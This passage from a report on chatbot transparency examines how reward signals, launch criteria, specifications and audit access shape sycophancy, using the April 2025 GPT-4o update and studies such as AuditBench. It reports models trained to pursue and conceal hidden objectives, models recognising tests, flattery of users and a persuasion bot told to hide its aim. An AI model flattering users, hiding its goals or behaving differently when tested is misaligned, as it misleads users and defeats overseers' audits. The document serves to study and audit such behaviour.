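Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt that told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Willison found that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. A company can avoid such gaps by automatically publishing each prompt when it goes live. In August 2026, the prompts were still public on xAI's GitHub page, which now calls the company SpaceXAI, but this does not establish that they match what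 Grok receives.

### Launch criteria

Companies sometimes mention in passing why they released, changed or withdrew a model. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer in experiments, and admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the new responses differed. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had flagged more content. In January 2026, it reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time because users preferred faster responses.

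Readers can infer from these notes that user preferences influence what OpenAI ships, but not how strong a preference has to be or which other results could outweigh it. A useful disclosure would separate tests that can stop a launch from tests that only inform staff. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and that it used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress.

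### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its most sycophantic release is detailed enough to check whether disclosing any of these layers beforehand would have warned people. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

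Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users in live tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test tracked it. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI weighed the positive measurements against the testers' unease and chose to launch.

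The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The specification would not have warned anyone about the update. In February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* included early results on how well its models followed the text. Someone who read this in April would have felt reassured. The specification became useful once the update was out, because critics could hold OpenAI to its own rule. Lambert considers this a major reason for every leading developer to publish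 a specification, and would rather have one than the details of a system prompt.

Publishing the system prompt would also have failed to reveal the main problem, because the update changed the model itself. A description of the training data would probably have helped little, since OpenAI's staff had the data and did not foresee the result. Statistics on which responses received a thumbs-up might have made the risk clear.

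A list of reward signals would have given informed readers a reason to worry. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already published an experiment in which a model trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to manipulate susceptible users. A researcher who saw that OpenAI was adding real thumbs ratings could have asked for the results of its sycophancy tests. But nobody could have predicted from the list how sycophantic the model would become. The same worry would also apply to updates that turn out fine, since OpenAI considers the signal useful in many cases.

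Disclosing the launch criteria would have made the worry much more specific. Readers would have seen that OpenAI counted thumbs ratings in its live tests as well as in training, and that none of the criteria tested for sycophancy. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was good for users.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy rate to publish. If a rule or common practice had required one, a sharp rise would have been the clearest warning, because readers don't need to know about reinforcement learning to understand it. The result would still have depended on the prompts. A test of whether the model gave up correct answers in arithmetic could have missed its tendency to encourage people's anger.

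Users learned little from OpenAI's release note of 25 April. It listed improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but it did not mention thumbs ratings or sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that its notes had lacked detail. Even a complete disclosure on launch day would have given outsiders little time to warn the company, which recognised the problem within about two days. Outsiders can give an early warning only if they get the information before the rollout, for example during the optional trial phase that OpenAI later proposed.

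### Why recipes do not predict behaviour

Someone who knows exactly how a company trained a model may still be wrong about how the model behaves. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version on tasks where mistakes matter. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They endorsed conspiracy theories, for example, and their accuracy fell especially sharply when users expressed vulnerability.

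In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) contains instructions for rewriting ordinary responses into warm ones, with empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, while preserving all facts and technical accuracy. If a company published those instructions in full, a reasonable reader would conclude that it had taken care to protect accuracy, even though the training made the models less reliable.

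Whether warmth training is dangerous may depend on the training data. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) studied a related problem, that warmth training makes models more likely to produce harmful content when users try to get around their safety rules. They asked whether the cause was warmth itself or the way researchers had built the data. For their own data, a language model rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming responses. They report improvements across three experiments on four models. If these results hold, two companies could both truthfully disclose "we trained for warmth" and have chatbots with quite different faults, depending on how the users in the training data behaved.

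System prompts can also have effects their writers didn't expect. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the topic. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, and so tried to match the company's views. xAI then changed the prompts and published the new ones on GitHub. Readers could see the correction there, but they would have had to use the chatbot to discover the problem.

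These cases are why a training recipe is a poor substitute for measuring a model's behavior, but knowing the recipe makes an unexpected result much easier to investigate. Ibrahim and colleagues could attribute the extra errors to warmth training because they had the original models for comparison.

### What design disclosure adds

Design information can help show what a company was trying to do. Lambert was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose. He considered it a simple error in training and testing, partly because people who shape model behaviour at several companies had told him that they did not think about user retention at all. Measuring how sycophantic the model was cannot settle this disagreement, because the result would be the same in either case. The reward signals, their weights and the record of the launch decision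 could at least narrow it. If they showed that OpenAI had chosen between two candidate models by comparing how long people used them, the suspicion that the sycophancy was deliberate would be much stronger.

A company can also disclose its reward signals earlier than its test results, because it chooses them before training starts. It can measure how often a model behaves a certain way only once there is a model to test, and how often this happens in deployment only once people are using it. Disclosing the reward signals gives a vaguer warning than a measured rate would, but early enough for the company to change course easily.

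The third advantage is that readers can anticipate behaviour that nobody has thought to test. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". A company that tested only for flattery and emotional reliance would not know how often its chatbot used teasers. But if it had disclosed that it rewarded the model whenever users sent another message, readers could have predicted that the chatbot would use some trick to keep users talking, though not which one. OpenAI's one-sentence note gives neither the rate of teasers nor their cause. They may have come from a reward signal, from example answers or from somewhere else, and readers can't judge whether similar behaviour will return without knowing which.

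### Secrecy, imitation, volume and verification

Companies can reasonably treat some of this information as a trade secret. Finding a good mix of signals takes many expensive experiments, and a rival with the exact weights, grader instructions and example answers could skip some of them. OpenAI cites competition as one reason it hides the reasoning that some of its models write before answering. Another is that this reasoning may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

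The argument is much weaker for basic facts about the design. A rival gains little from learning that OpenAI trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI disclosed this a week after the update. Meta's researchers published numerical weights, though for experimental versions of the model. Companies can say whether they use user ratings or retention in training without revealing the rest of their method.

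Imitation can be a problem even without commercial rivalry. Meta's results would help a company that wanted a more ingratiating chatbot, since they show how many more hearts a given increase in weight produced. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have given up most of their copyright over their specifications so that others can copy them freely. The specifications are the layer they share most freely, but they also reveal the least about training.

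The volume of material is another obstacle. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification had 63 pages. Willison put Anthropic's constitution at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.5. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and each could combine many small changes to training. Publishing all of it would make the one line about thumbs ratings hard to find. Companies could put the few facts most relevant to users on a first page and leave the rest to specialists, but a company that chooses those facts itself will tend to pick flattering ones.

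The most serious objection is that outsiders can't check what a company publishes about its design. One commenter on the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that calling a public specification complete is nearly useless unless the company also commits to keeping it complete. Otherwise, the company could adopt a secret specification the following year without breaking any promise. The commenter asks for the same openness about models that a company uses only internally.

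Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission, as Weiss did when he extracted the constitution and Willison did when he searched Grok's published prompts. Both cases involved text that a model had memorised or received with each conversation, but a chatbot can't reproduce its reward weights in the same way. To check a company's account of those, someone needs access to its training records. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the company having a strong reason to fear being caught in a lie.

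### Twitter's ranking code

A useful precedent comes from Twitter, which on 31 March 2023 published much of the code that determined which posts its users saw. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why readers learned less from the code than they might have expected.

The code described a standard system for predicting engagement. For each post, machine-learning models estimated the probability that a user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

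score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Posts with higher scores appeared higher in the feed. But the release did not include the trained models that produced the probabilities or the data behind them, because these would have exposed users' private information. So nobody could use the code to find out why a given user had seen a given post. Twitter also left out most of the code for detecting posts that broke its rules, because it feared people would exploit it.

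Narayanan considered the list of weights the most important disclosure. Twitter changed the weights often, so it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately. From the list, he could tell that the formula apparently did not reward posts merely for making people pause, and that it gave a high weight to signs that a user did not want to see a post. He considered both good for users. Twitter had already updated the list once by the time he wrote.

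Readers could misinterpret even a published number. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but this did not mean that two to four times as many people saw those posts. The effect on reach depended on how users and the ranking system responded to each other, and only Twitter could measure it.

The release did help settle some specific questions. In NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a researcher used the code to refute a rumour that Twitter was hiding posts about Ukraine. He doubted that outsiders could learn much more without the model's parameters and data. Twitter had also just raised the price of access to its data to about $500,000 a year, which made the algorithm's effects harder to study.

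Narayanan concluded that platforms should disclose how they configure their systems, including the signals they use and how they define engagement, which they can do without releasing the code. A chatbot's reward signals and their weights are the nearest equivalent, but they are less informative than Twitter's. Twitter's formula ranked posts directly every time someone opened the app, whereas a reward signal acts only during training, and its effect depends on what the model learns from it. Anyone who asks chatbot companies for reward weights should therefore also ask for measurements of the resulting behaviour.

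Publishing the configuration could also help people manipulate the system. People who know that a chatbot learns from thumbs ratings might organise to rate certain political answers highly. Narayanan rejects this as an argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. Publishing that ratings count, and roughly how much, also helps manipulators less than publishing the filters that screen the ratings.

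### A minimal useful disclosure

The most useful facts about a chatbot's design would fit on about two pages. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update already includes some of them.

| | Used as a reward in training? | Used in the launch decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Yes, new in this update; weight not given | Yes |
| Users' choices between two responses | Not stated | Yes |
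| Patterns of use | Not stated | Yes, but not which patterns |
| Sycophancy tests | Not stated | No |
| Expert testers' impressions | Not applicable | Considered and overruled |

OpenAI could have given these answers without revealing trade secrets, and they would have been most useful before 24 April. The entries marked "not stated" also matter, because if "patterns of use" included the length of conversations, OpenAI might have favoured a model that held people's attention even though no reward signal was explicitly based on attention.

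For each release, a company should state at least the following:

- whether retention, conversation length, number of messages, subscriptions or advertising revenue affected training, the choice between candidate models, or the settings of the finished product;
- whether user ratings affected any of these, and whether the raters were judging answers to their own questions;
- the approximate weight of each such signal, with a measurement of how sycophancy, dependence cues and engagement-seeking changed when the company added it;
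- which tests could have stopped the launch, their thresholds, and any result or staff objection that the company overruled;
- which version of the specification applied, and whether any unpublished rules applied as well;
- the dated system prompt, including any instructions about tone, memory or keeping the conversation going;
- what has changed in these answers since the previous release.

Georgetown Law goes further on incentives, asking whether companies have run live tests comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour to measure the effect on retention or paid subscriptions, and what they found. It also asks who authorised each release and how far executives' pay depends on measures such as daily messages per user. The results of live tests belong in a minimal disclosure if they influenced a launch. Executive pay is less directly connected to the chatbot's behaviour, but it could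 help explain why a company overruled its testers.

Questions about retention should also cover any signal that the company chose or kept because it predicted retention or revenue. Otherwise, a company that trains on heart reactions could truthfully answer that it does not train on retention. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave a larger share of hearts were more likely to return, so a company might adopt hearts for that reason.

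A company can keep exact weights private if it gives a range and the measured effect. For example, the invented company with the health chatbot could write that predicted thumbs ratings made up between 5% and 15% of the typical difference in reward between two responses. It could add that the released version endorsed false health beliefs in 9% of test responses, compared with 6% for a version trained without those ratings, and that it released the former because users preferred it. A rival could not rebuild the chatbot from that statement. Readers would learn that the company had accepted more flattery in exchange for higher ratings, and could ask it to justify that choice.

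## What researchers and auditors learn from each kind of access

Outsiders can check a company's account of its chatbot only with the access the company gives them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) name the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, as any user can. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Design disclosure makes some of this outside-the-box information public.

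### The dispute over queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a fault but never rule one out, because there are too many possible prompts to test. They give the example of an auditor checking for sycophancy, in this case whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the replies. White-box access would also let the auditor train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, the model would lack the information it needs to pander.

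That result would be reassuring, but auditors will rarely get it. A capable model given the phrase "as a lifelong conservative" almost certainly represents the user's politics internally, and the classifier would detect this whether or not the model uses it to flatter the user.

Their case for outside-the-box access is more practical. An auditor who learns that a narrow group of people rated the training responses knows which biases to test for. An auditor who has the company's internal test results can focus on what the company didn't test. Documents can also help auditors trace a fault to a decision, which they can't do from replies alone.

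Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. Their main reason is that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, while a reply is evidence about the particular model under test. Query tests are also easy to repeat, and an auditor can use the same test on competing products and keep using it after a company changes its methods. If the product is public, the auditor doesn't need the company's cooperation.

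Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of such tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, because chatbots have behaved differently through the API and on the consumer website, and some models recognise tests. They do concede that queries can't establish what developers intended, and under American law blame often depends on intent. They cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. An earlier audit of the ranking objective might have made the company justify that weight.

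The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both describe queries as useful but sometimes insufficient, and they differ mainly on how much more access auditors should routinely get.

### Finding a planted objective

Anthropic tested the value of access directly in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the aim to find it.

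The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the supposed quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these quirks and trained it not to reveal this. The resulting model tried to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for. The researchers called this reward model sycophancy, because the model was trying to please its grader rather than the user. A chatbot trained on users' ratings has a similar incentive to please its users.

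Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. In a summary of the experiment, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

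This evidence is striking but weak. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The fourth team also had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which it needed.

### AuditBench

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), provides many more trials. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. They trained each copy either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on fictional documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train it not to admit the behaviour when asked. This made 56 models in all. Three of the behaviours are close to the subject of this report: always flattering the user, trying to make the user emotionally attached, and deferring to users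 who are wrong.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
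| Chat and many passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many invented user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words were already written | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only query access to the model being tested, and they use many prompts written by a second model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that used the tested model's activations helped on some of the easier models, but never as much as the best query tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

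More information sometimes made the agents worse at finding planted behaviours. Agents that received Petri's reports spent less time questioning the model and often chased suspicions raised in the reports. For example, one model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

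Chat alone was enough for the agent to identify flattery and emotional attachment, because the models showed both in ordinary replies. Deference was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone, and in 41 with Petri's reports, which came from longer conversations. An outsider with an account can therefore hope to discover that a chatbot flatters people, but may need longer conversations before concluding that it doesn't defer to them.

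These success rates overstate how reliable such an audit would be, because an agent that made nine false accusations and one true one still counted as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges from a company's normal training. The "queries" here also include some that a consumer website doesn't allow, such as those that write the opening words of a reply or remove the chat format.

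*AuditBench* seems to contradict the Anthropic experiment, in which only the team limited to queries failed. The most likely explanation is that none of the agents in *AuditBench* had the training data. If so, auditors who have to choose between training data and weights should ask for samples of the data first.

Researchers and auditors can also learn from being allowed to train a copy of the model further. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples of admitting or correctly denying factual mistakes. After this training, asking the model directly about secret instructions in its system prompt exposed nearly all of them, up from none before.

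### Turning a specification into a test

When a company has published a specification, an auditor knows what to look for. To test OpenAI's rule against isolating users, for example, the auditor first thinks of situations in which a chatbot might break it, such as those of the woman whose sister hasn't called and a widower who has skipped his bridge club to chat. The auditor turns these into prompts, collects the replies, and gives a grader the rule, the conversation and a note on what counts as compliance. The note might say that the reply may comfort the user but must not present the chatbot as a replacement for other people. If 30 of 200 replies break the rule, the gap between the claim and the behaviour is 15%.

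Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, did this for 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each. They argued that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when the company's own model is the judge. By that standard, Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, notes that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google DeepMind's models. Google's lower figure may therefore not reflect a broken promise.

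Flaws in the rules caused some of the failures. OpenAI's specification required models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. The graders therefore marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the rule was meant to prevent imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would draw a mix of good and bad replies, so their percentages don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

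In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test uses 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so it can't measure compliance with any single clause, such as the one on sycophancy. OpenAI calls it a low-resolution view and says the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously".

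An outside test of the same older model gave a very different impression. Rhodes and Singer (2026) report in *BMMS* that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's specification, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's prompts were everyday requests, whereas Rhodes and Singer tested each rule four times, ending with a prompt that pressed the model to break it. They also left out rules they couldn't test without requesting prohibited content, and models usually obey those rules.

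The unit of counting can matter just as much. Suppose a model complies with 72% of prompts, each rule has four prompts, and a rule counts as kept only if the model complies with all four. If the results are independent, the model will fail

1 − 0.72⁴ ≈ 73%

of the rules. A company could describe that model as 72% compliant, and a critic could say that it breaks 73% of its rules, without either of them making an error.

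The main grader in *BMMS* was Claude Opus 4.5, which might have favoured Claude. Rhodes and Singer rescored the stored replies with graders from two other companies. The models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement that one chatbot follows its rules better than another is therefore more reliable than a statement about how well either follows them.

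### When the rule itself is at fault

A low score may also mean that no reply could have satisfied the specification. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They gave the requests to 12 models and measured how much the replies differed. The five OpenAI models all broke OpenAI's specification on the same request in 1.1% of randomly chosen cases, but in 5.1% of cases where they disagreed strongly with each other. If all five models break the rules despite taking different approaches, the rules may conflict.

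Graders also had trouble with the specification. Zhang and colleagues used three graders, and any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Many of the disagreements came from interpreting the same wording differently. Publishing more examples with each rule would make both training and auditing easier.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text of OpenAI's August 2026 specification rather than testing models. They split it into 405 rules and had Claude Opus 5 search related rules for contradictions. The search cost about $56 and found 13 possible contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

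One of the five involves sycophancy. A mother describes conduct that puts her child at risk, then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One passage allows polite answers that avoid worsening a user's self-image, and another prohibits flattery. A frank reply arguably satisfies both, since the first passage permits such answers but doesn't require them. But a grader judging a reassuring reply has to decide which passage matters more, and that decision could raise or lower the rate of sycophancy a company reports.

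Xie and colleagues also point out that outsiders don't know which version of the specification a company used to train a given model, so a failed test could mean either that training didn't work or that the company wrote the rule after training the model. Disclosing the version would take almost no effort and would make every test of this kind easier to interpret.

Chan proposes that companies report a test result for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why they have none. He warns that companies under pressure to show compliance may make their rules vaguer or drop the ones that are hard to follow. An auditor should therefore check the scores and also compare each new specification with the last one.

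### One company tests another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models through the API, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used simulated users to compare GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3. In the worst cases, which were most common with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, a model validated the harmful decisions of a simulated user who seemed delusional. OpenAI's tests of Claude covered other subjects, such as hallucination and conflicting instructions.

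A rival has the skill to test a model well and no reason to go easy on it. Anthropic's findings are more credible because one of its own models was among the worst. But a rival may unintentionally design tests that suit its own products, since it developed the two together. The exercise also depended on both companies agreeing to it. Neither company got access to the other's reward signals or training data, so Anthropic could report that GPT-4.1 was sycophantic but couldn't explain why.

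### Confidential access and what it costs

Companies could show auditors their records without publishing them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the company's offices, or run tests on its servers without being able to copy the model. They cite the examples of nuclear inspectors, who visit the plants they inspect, and financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements.

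METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what this arrangement can achieve. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That question is unrelated to flattery, but the same arrangement could apply to reward signals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

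METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

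Confidential access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Outsiders could notice this difference in tone only by seeing both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models concerned were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

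The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't examine it and propose a different one. The problem would be smaller for a simple factual claim about a chatbot. If a company states that it has never rewarded long conversations, an auditor could read the list of reward signals and publish whether that is true, and the company would have little to redact. A claim that a certain reward signal increased flattery would be more like METR's conclusions, because readers would want to see the comparison behind it.

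An auditor's contract should therefore include at least the two rights that METR had. If it doesn't, readers can't tell whether the auditor's report is complete or missing its most important parts.

### Which question needs which disclosure

Researchers need deployment rates to learn how common a behaviour is. An auditor with confidential access to samples of conversations could check the rates the company reports.

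Researchers can compare chatbots by querying them. They need to know which version they are testing, but nothing about reward signals.

Finding the cause of a chatbot's behavior requires design information and usually an experiment. An auditor who finds thousands of flattering replies in the training data has good reason to suspect that they made the chatbot flatter users, but only a comparison with a version trained without those replies can confirm it. Outsiders can't train a second version of a commercial model, so they need the company to publish its own comparisons or let an auditor request them.

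Auditors need both kinds of disclosure to predict a model's behavior. If they had measured only the quirks that Marks and colleagues rewarded, they would have had no reason to expect the model to exploit others. Knowing the model's objective would have let them predict this, and they could have used the invented documents as a list of what to test next. They would still have needed the tests to find out how often the model exploited those other quirks.

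## What users do with each kind of disclosure

Most users will not audit a chatbot or study its reward weights. At most, they will notice a sentence or two near the chat window. In 2026, two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance, tested how such sentences affect users. In one, people talked to a flattering chatbot about their own quarrels, and some saw a warning. In the other, people discussed policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and some saw its instructions first.

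### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had been in a conflict, for example because they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 people in the final sample discussed their conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The model's system prompt told it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest steps such as an apology unless the user asked about them.

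Everyone used the same chatbot. The researchers randomly varied the banner above the chat:

- no banner;
- an identity label, "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a sycophancy warning, which explained that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- an impact warning, which added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

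| Compared with no banner | Identity label | Sycophancy warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

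Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither reliably made them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. People also felt just as understood, validated and cared for as they did without a warning. The identity label had no detectable effect on anything.

The results don't rule out that warnings affect how right people feel. For the impact warning, the 95% confidence interval included a reduction of up to 0.20, which is larger than the researchers' own threshold. The estimated effect on feeling in the right (−0.09) was also nearly as large as the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), so the contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

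Any benefit would still be small compared with the harm. The standard deviation on a seven-point scale can't be much more than 3 points, so a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations is at most about 0.6 points, and probably about half that. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier study of live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot raised people's sense of being in the right by about one point.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations, which they did not test. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A warning may also give users a false sense that they understand the chatbot, which could make them rely on it more. The paper also cites earlier research on flattery between people, which found that flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

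### Showing users a chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 adults in the UK to rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra and rated the policy again. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

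A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card and a banner with an identity label, based on the European Commission's design for marking AI-generated content. The rest saw the same label with an intent disclosure. Their card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its main instructions and explained that the chatbot would hide its aim. Their chat banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Participants who saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds.

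Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure, 13.1 points among those who saw only the identity label, and 6.3 points among those who saw the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's initial views, the researchers estimated that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2; d = 0.25). They could rule out an effect of the identity label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

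The identity label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In the group without the label, 98% knew this, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The intent disclosure made people look for flaws in the arguments more often and find the chatbot colder and more manipulative. In their messages, 15.5% of those who saw it openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no disclosure. The disclosure didn't make people significantly angrier or lead them to cut the conversation short. It did lead them to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against the campaign.

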